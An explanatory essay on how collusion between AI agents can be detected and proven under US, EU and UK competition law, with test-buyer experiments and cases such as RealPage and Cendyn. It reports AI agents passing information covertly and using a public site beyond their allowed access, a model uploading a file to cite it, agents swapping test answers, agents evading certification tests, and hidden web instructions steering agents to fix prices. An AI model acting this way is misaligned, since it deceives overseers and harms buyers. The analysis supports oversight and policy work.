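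Two of the six cases in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* involved agents sharing information with each other. In one, models used a software repository as a message board. In the other, agents passed files through a public hosting site although their task allowed only local files. Outsiders could use such reports to look for similar traces elsewhere. A developer's report also settles attribution, whereas the wiki investigators had to rely on five kinds of indirect evidence that still left room for doubt.

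The reports can't show how common collusion is. OpenAI describes them as individual instances and, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, as an initial set that does not reflect the full range or severity of cases. According to the same article, the company has acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders made them public. It had not mentioned the wiki because it did not consider the activity a security incident and thought it resembled behaviour it had already reported.

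Publication targets also don't shorten the time before anyone notices a problem. In one case, a model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as a source. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates this to October 2025, while Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* says it was discovered on 25 May 2026. OpenAI published the case 114 days after the discovery. Many websites would have deleted their server logs by then.

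A developer should warn affected sites before it publishes anything. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki, told Reuters that OpenAI sent him an unsigned email only a few hours after the news agency had given the company its findings on further sites. The Standard quotes him as saying that the email fell "considerably short" of what he had expected. An earlier warning would have let him save records while they still existed.

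Developers in a voluntary reporting scheme can choose not to publish an incident, and those outside it have not agreed to publish at all, so the absence of a report is weak evidence that nothing happened. OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators, and is working on ways to report incidents to the US government. Fixed criteria for publication would make the absence of a report more informative, particularly if an outside auditor could check the cases a company had decided not to publish. Reports pose little privacy risk if they leave out users' data, although a detailed account of a task can still identify the customer who set it.

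### Bargaining in private

All these methods need a record held by someone other than the colluders, and agents that negotiate privately may not leave one. An article on the payments news site PYMNTS contrasts them with agents whose posted prices authorities can audit. Agents bargaining over the last seat on a flight could reach cartel-like outcomes through exchanges that nobody records and that people might be unable to read.

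Part of this record exists, because a buyer's agent can keep its side of each conversation. A consumer group could collect transcripts from many buyers and compare the offers they received. Volunteers would have to share what they bought and how much they were willing to pay, and they might not be typical customers.

An authority could also send its own test buyers. Suppose 200 of them each ask airlines A and B for a seat on the same route. Each tells A, but not B, the most they will pay, which is set at $300 or $400 by coin toss. If B's first offers average $320 to the 100 buyers who told A $300 and $360 to the 100 who told A $400, B has probably learned what they told A. With a standard deviation of $50 in each group, the standard error of the difference is about $7, so a $40 gap is far too large to be chance. A shared model or a rise in fuel costs can't explain the gap, because the coin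 toss makes the two groups alike in everything else.

The test shows that information reached B, but not how. The airlines' agents may have exchanged messages, or both airlines may use a pricing service that pools what customers tell them. The test would also miss agents that had agreed never to sell below $300, because B would then make the same offers to both groups. To detect such an agreement, the authority would need final prices and costs to test whether the airlines were competing, and the prices may be as private as the bargaining.

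Conversations between the sellers' own agents are harder still to uncover, because only the sellers could have kept a copy. Competition authorities uncover secret human cartels partly by rewarding the first member to confess. Idowu and colleagues note that the truck maker MAN escaped a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel to the European Commission. They propose a similar reward for the first agent that reports a collusive scheme and hands over its logs. An agent could invent a scheme to earn the reward, so its report would need support from records it could not have written. To confess, a company also has to know what its agents have agreed, and if it kept no logs it may have nothing to offer.

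A law could require both sides to log negotiations between agents. Sellers willing to fix prices might ignore that rule too, but an inspector could find a missing log without understanding what the agents had said.

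## What conduct alone can prove in law

A competition authority that finds no log, or a customer who suspects an overcharge, may have only the sellers' conduct as evidence in court. American and European law both let sellers watch and adapt to their rivals, even when prices end up high, but prohibit them from acting together. Either kind of conduct can lead to identical prices, and a court may have to decide from those prices which one occurred.

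### Parallel prices in American law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement, but a claimant can prove one without a witness to it or a document recording it if the circumstantial evidence is strong enough. Three Supreme Court decisions govern how strong that evidence must be.

In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), film distributors had all refused to let a suburban Baltimore cinema show new films first. Each distributor had its own reasons to prefer the larger audiences downtown. The US Supreme Court let a jury's verdict for the distributors stand, holding that parallel behaviour does not itself amount to an agreement.

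In *Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986), American television makers claimed that Japanese rivals had conspired for two decades to drive them out of the market with low prices. The Supreme Court held that, to get past summary judgment and reach trial, the American companies needed evidence that tends to exclude the possibility that the rivals acted independently.

In *Twombly* (2007), customers alleged that regional telephone companies had agreed to stay out of each other's territories. The Court held that the complaint that opens a case must contain facts that make an agreement plausible, and that parallel conduct alone is not enough.

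The early stages matter most to an outsider, because a claimant has to write the complaint without the defendants' internal records. If the complaint survives, the claimant can demand those records in a process called discovery. At a civil trial, the claimant must show that an agreement is more likely than not, while a criminal prosecutor must prove it beyond reasonable doubt.

### Plus factors and the text-messaging case

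A plus factor is evidence beyond parallel conduct that makes an agreement more likely than independent action. Courts usually look for a motive to conspire, conduct that would hurt a seller acting alone, and traditional signs of conspiracy such as meetings or exchanges of confidential data.

A complaint against four American mobile carriers alleged all of these. The carriers sold 90% of the country's text-messaging services and belonged to a trade association where they allegedly exchanged price information. Although their costs were falling steeply, they allegedly switched suddenly from varied, complicated pricing to a uniform structure and then raised prices by a third. In 2010 a federal appeals court in Chicago let the case go ahead.

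*In re Text Messaging Antitrust Litigation* (Posner, 2015) explains why the same court ended the case after three years of discovery produced no proof of an agreement. The price of a single message had risen from 5 cents or less in 2005 to 20 cents at all four carriers by late 2008, but in ten separate steps. For most of that time, T-Mobile charged 5 cents less than Sprint. AT&T waited several months to see whether Sprint's increase would anger the public before following it. The price increases came well after the trade association's meetings, and nobody could show what the carriers had told each other there.

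The claimants relied mainly on two emails from a T-Mobile employee. In one he called a price rise "colusive", and in the other he wrote that rivals were raising prices but T-Mobile didn't have to follow. Posner took the second remark as a sign that there was no agreement, since a company that had agreed to follow would be under pressure to do so.

The carriers also had an innocent reason to raise prices. Heavy users had moved to monthly plans, so the customers still paying per message sent few messages and hardly noticed the price. Sprint estimated that one increase would cost most of them 74 cents a month. The carriers had little reason to risk prosecution over a small and shrinking part of their business.

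Posner accepted that the carriers might have colluded tacitly, which is lawful. In his view, the evidence was as consistent with independent parallel behaviour as with an agreement, which means a likelihood ratio of about 1. He noted that several economic signs of a cartel, such as market shares that never change or prices that stay high when a cut would be profitable, are also as likely under tacit collusion as under an agreement.

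### The European rule

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without reaching an agreement. This prohibition is broader than the American rule, but a concerted practice still requires some direct or indirect contact between the firms. British law has a similar prohibition.

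The leading case on parallel prices is *Wood Pulp II* (1993). Producers of wood pulp, the raw material for paper, announced their prices every quarter, at about the same time and often at the same level. The European Commission treated this as evidence of coordination. The Court of Justice appointed economists, who found that buyers wanted early announcements to plan their own costs, and that prices could be similar because there were few sellers and prices were widely known. The Court held that parallel conduct proves concertation only if there is no other plausible explanation, and it annulled the Commission's finding.

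*Eturas* (2016) shows how little contact may be enough to establish collusion. Lithuanian travel agencies that had not spoken to each other sold trips through a shared online booking system. Its administrator sent them a message through the system announcing a 3% limit on discounts, then changed the software so that larger discounts took extra steps.

The Court of Justice held that sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency knew its contents. If other evidence showed that an agency knew, a court could presume that it had taken part in the collusion. The agency could rebut the presumption by publicly distancing itself from the limit, reporting it to the authorities, or offering other evidence, such as a record of regularly giving discounts above the limit. If an agency did not know about the message, the limit in the software was not enough on its own to prove that it had taken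 part.

### Two agents that never exchange a message

Suppose sellers A and B each run a pricing agent. The agents read each other's public prices, match any change within seconds and answer every price cut with a deeper one until both prices recover. The agents never exchange messages, and the sellers have never been in contact.

An economist would probably call this collusion. An American court would probably dismiss the case, because matching prices is parallel conduct and punishing price cuts is how tacit collusion works. A European court would probably reach the same result under *Wood Pulp II*, since each company may have separately bought an agent that learned that undercutting is unprofitable. In both systems, the case lacks a link between the companies.

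More price data would not supply it. Suppose an investigator starts by putting competition at 90%, tacit collusion at 9% and an agreement at 1%. Suppose also that punishment of price cuts has an 80% chance of appearing under either form of collusion and a 5% chance under competition. These figures are illustrative. Once the punishment appears, the probabilities become:

| Explanation | Before | Before × chance of the evidence | After |
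|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 90% | 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045 | 36% |
| Tacit collusion | 9% | 0.09 × 0.80 = 0.072 | 58% |
| Agreement | 1% | 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.008 | 6% |

The sellers are now probably colluding, but an agreement is still unlikely. Even if further evidence ruled out competition, the probability of an agreement would rise only to 10%.

A different fact could change the legal result.

| Added fact | Effect in the US | Effect in the EU |
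|---|---|---|
| Managers agreed to match prices before switching the agents on | Direct evidence of an agreement | The same |
| Both companies knowingly feed private, current data to a service that advises them both | A strong plus factor, probably enough for a complaint to survive | The exchange may itself be a concerted practice |
| A shared service announces a limit on discounts, and both companies read it and comply | Supports an inference of agreement | A presumption that both took part |
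| An agent posts and withdraws future prices that no customer can pay yet | May be a signal, as in the airline fare case | May be a signal, unless customers use the announcements |
| A's instructions tell its agent to punish price cuts | Shows A's intent, but not B's consent | The same |
| Both agents use the same model but share no private data | Adds little | Adds little |

AI agents weaken this approach because courts have partly relied on how hard it is to coordinate without talking. The better agents are at tacit collusion, the less their success proves about an agreement. If human sellers would manage a sudden, complicated pricing change 50% of the time with an agreement and 5% of the time without one, the change has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of an agreement. If agents would also manage it 50% of the time with an agreement, but could manage it 40% of the time just by watching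 each other, the ratio would be only 1.25.

### The algorithm cases

The poster sellers in *Topkins* were easy to prosecute because they had discussed prices before anyone wrote the code. David Topkins pleaded guilty in 2015. The next year the UK's Competition and Markets Authority fined Trod, another poster seller, for a similar arrangement on Amazon's British site. Trod's partner, GB eye, had reported the scheme and paid no fine.

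RealPage's software recommends rents to landlords. The US government alleged that it let competing landlords coordinate by pooling confidential data, which critics called illegal "algorithmic collusion" (Rico, 2025). The Justice Department filed a proposed settlement in November 2025. According to ProPublica, RealPage agreed to stop offering software that bases its recommendations on sensitive, non-public data shared among landlords, and to stop the market surveys that collected such data. Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing* (2025) reports that RealPage also accepted a monitor for three years. The deal needed a judge's approval, and it did not decide whether the landlords had made an agreement. Its limits concern non-public data, so a similar order would hardly affect two agents that read each other's posted prices.

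Two appeals courts have considered cases about hotels that used the same pricing software, made by Cendyn. The claimants in both cases alleged a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which a supplier is the hub, its contracts with competing sellers are the spokes, and an agreement among the sellers is the rim.

The first case concerned hotels on the Las Vegas Strip. On appeal, the claimants dropped the claim that the hotels had agreed with one another and argued only that their separate software licences had together raised prices. Bea (2025) rejected this argument in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, writing for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The court held that paying for advice did not restrict how any hotel priced its rooms. The hotels had adopted the software at different times over a decade and could refuse its recommendations. The complaint did not allege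 that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels*, 2026).

In July 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, revived a similar case against casino hotels in Atlantic City, *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment*. Paul, Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino Hotels* lists the allegations that persuaded the court:

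- **Parallel conduct:** the hotels used the software at the same time, and room rates rose by $15 to $60 while occupancy fell.
- **Motive:** the hotels had been through years of financial hardship, in a concentrated market that was hard to enter.
- **Conduct against self-interest:** guests also gamble, so an empty room costs a casino more than the room rate.
- **Signs of conspiracy:** the hotels supplied private data, met at industry events, knew which rivals used Cendyn and abruptly changed long-standing practices.

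The hotels replied that they could always override the software. According to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), the court was not persuaded, because the hotels allegedly accepted about 90% of the recommendations, could override them only in "need and extreme circumstances", and were scored on how often they did so. The court also did not expect the claimants to explain, before discovery, how secret software worked.

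Law firms disagree about whether the two decisions conflict. Willkie's *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels* (2026) argues that they do, while Arnold & Porter consider them largely compatible. The second view is more convincing because Bea wrote that hotels would "undoubtedly" break the law if they agreed among themselves to follow a third party's recommendations, and that sharing confidential data might have changed his analysis. Holland & Knight (2026) see an emerging consensus that a claim can survive if the software pooled competitors' private data.

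The hotels' 90% acceptance rate does not distinguish the cases, though Arnold & Porter also treat the hotels' adherence to the software as a difference between them. The Las Vegas complaint quoted Cendyn's marketing claim that hotels accepted its recommendations 90% of the time. The rate is also weak evidence of collusion, because a hotel that had bought good software would usually follow it whatever its rivals did. Penalising overrides is better evidence, since a supplier that only sells advice has less reason to care whether customers take it.

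The Atlantic City decision allows the case to proceed but proves nothing about the hotels or the software. Lower courts still reach different results. Arnold & Porter cite a 2024 decision that allowed a claim over the rental software Yardi and a 2026 decision that dismissed one against the travel technology company Amadeus.

None of these cases involved agents that learned to coordinate by themselves. But the Third Circuit discussed how AI could let competitors coordinate "without ever communicating with each other" and police price cuts in real time. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Amicus Brief in Cornish Adebiyi v. Caesars* (2025) had urged the court to take account of what AI makes possible. This can help plaintiffs by making a conspiracy through software more believable, but it can also help defendants by making an agreement less necessary. Unlike the Atlantic City claimants,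 a customer of A and B could not point to private data flowing through a hub.

### California's AB 325

*AB 325* (2025) amended California's antitrust law, the Cartwright Act, effective January 2026. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price or another commercial term. The data do not have to be private.

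The law prohibits using or supplying such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also prohibits coercing another person into adopting the price the algorithm recommends. The ban on coercion does not require an agreement among competitors, so a software supplier that threatened to cut off sellers who ignored its prices might break it even if those sellers had never heard of each other.

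The law also makes it easier to start a case. A complaint must allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible, but it need not allege facts that tend to exclude independent action. Some federal courts had required such facts at this stage, although *Matsushita* concerned a later stage, when claimants have already seen the defendants' records. The change applies to every Cartwright Act claim, whether or not it involves software.

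A and B might be using a common pricing algorithm if they bought the same program, and perhaps even if they gave the same language model each other's public prices. That alone would not be illegal. A claimant would have to plead a plausible conspiracy and eventually prove it, and in the text-messaging case a plausible complaint failed for lack of proof. The new rule could still help claimants in cases involving agents, because discovery may be the only way to obtain the agents' instructions and logs.

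### From the agent to the firm

Software cannot be a defendant, so a court has to decide when an agent's conduct counts as its owner's. Prompers, Ford and Plötz, lawyers at Linklaters, conclude that companies cannot escape liability just because an algorithm made the decision. They expect regulators to ask whether a company could have predicted or prevented the outcome. In its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the European Commission similarly compares a pricing algorithm to an employee or consultant working under the firm's direction or control.

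EU law treats employees and contractors differently. A firm answers for its employees' collusion even if its managers knew nothing about it. In *VM Remonts* (2016), an outside consultant had used one bidder's prices to prepare competing bids for a Latvian school-food contract. The Court of Justice held that a bidder was responsible for an independent contractor's conduct only if it directed or controlled the contractor, knew of the scheme and meant to contribute, or could reasonably have foreseen the scheme and accepted the risk. An AI agent that a shop instructs and runs itself looks more like an employee, while a pricing service that an outside supplier controls looks more like a contractor.

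American companies are also liable for what their employees do, sometimes even when the employees disobey instructions. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), an appeals court upheld an antitrust conviction although the hotel's purchasing agent had acted against instructions. By analogy, telling an AI agent not to collude might not protect its owner.

It is less clear whether two agents can form the agreement itself. Suppose A's and B's agents exchange messages and settle on a price of $10, and no person at either company knows. American commercial law offers some support for calling this an agreement, because in most states electronic agents can form a contract even if no human reviewed the terms. But courts in Section 1 cases usually look for a conscious commitment to a common scheme, and a criminal conviction would normally require proof of intent. *Eturas* raises a similar problem,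 because a court would have to decide whether a company knows about a message that only its agent has read.

Responsibility is even harder to assign when an outsider manipulates the agents. Prompers and colleagues warn that hidden instructions in web pages could lead rival firms' agents to coordinate prices. A firm that did not write those instructions and could not have foreseen them has a stronger defence than one that ignored repeated warnings from its own monitoring system.

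### Agents that cheat on a task

Agents' behaviour can be called "collusion" without falling under competition law. Section 1 requires an agreement that harms competition in a relevant market, which in Bea's case was hotel rooms on the Las Vegas Strip. The agents that shared answers on the German wiki sold nothing, so there is no obvious market in which they reduced competition. They also had a single operator. Since *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984), American courts have held that a company cannot conspire with its wholly owned subsidiary, and by the same reasoning it cannot conspire with its own software.

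Collusion between agents from two different companies does not necessarily raise a competition law issue. Suppose two AI developers' agents swapped answers to a public test that customers use to compare models. The developers are competitors, but sharing answers does not fix a price or limit what either company sells. Customers might have a complaint about misleading advertising, and the test's organisers about a breach of their rules. Competition law would be relevant if the companies agreed not to outdo each other on the test so that both could spend less on improving their models, because customers would lose the benefit of that rivalry.

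### Whether the law should change

The economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow argued in 2013 that the Sherman Act should prohibit tacit collusion as well as agreements, since both harm buyers in the same way. Posner replied in the text-messaging decision that a seller has to charge something, and in a market with few sellers and identical products, the most profitable price may be the one its rivals already charge. If that price were illegal, the seller might have to prove that its price only covered its costs, and courts would end up regulating prices as they once did for public utilities. A newcomer that charged the going rate would also be breaking the law, which could discourage it from entering. Kaplow had drawn on a 1969 article by Posner himself, as Verizon's lawyer in the case noted in an article published by Competition Policy International (2018).

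Posner's objection is weaker for software. A judge can hardly tell a manager to forget that rivals will match a price cut, but a regulator could require an agent to choose prices as if they would not match it, and regret audits could check whether it did. Such a rule would still punish sellers whose agents had only learned badly. A columnist in Mint who once feared that the law could not reach colluding algorithms now warns that the doctrine that does may be too broad.

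*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that reasoning agents could make it impossible to tell collusion from competition using legal evidence, even though collusion would harm buyers just as much. It proposes that agents be certified before they make market decisions, by passing tests of their behaviour in representative market situations. A regulator would then only need to show that a seller had used an uncertified agent, not prove an agreement or trust the agent's written reasoning.

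The difficulty is choosing the situations. Agents' prices depend on their instructions and their rivals, so a certificate would have to cover the model, its instructions and its rivals, and a seller might need a new one after every update. Small sellers would probably struggle most with the cost. An agent that recognised the test could also pass it and collude later. The position paper offers early evidence that developers can steer agents towards competitive prices, but says that nobody has yet developed a comprehensive certification.

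Legislators can also prohibit particular practices, such as pooling private data or coercing sellers to follow recommendations. A company can tell in advance whether it would break such a rule, which makes these rules fairer than a ban on high prices. They would not cover A and B, which need neither practice.

In a market investigation, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority can already order changes if features of a market harm competition, even if no company has broken the law. For A and B, it might order a delay before either agent could react to the other's price. This avoids punishing companies for something their agents learned without instruction, but customers who overpaid get nothing back.
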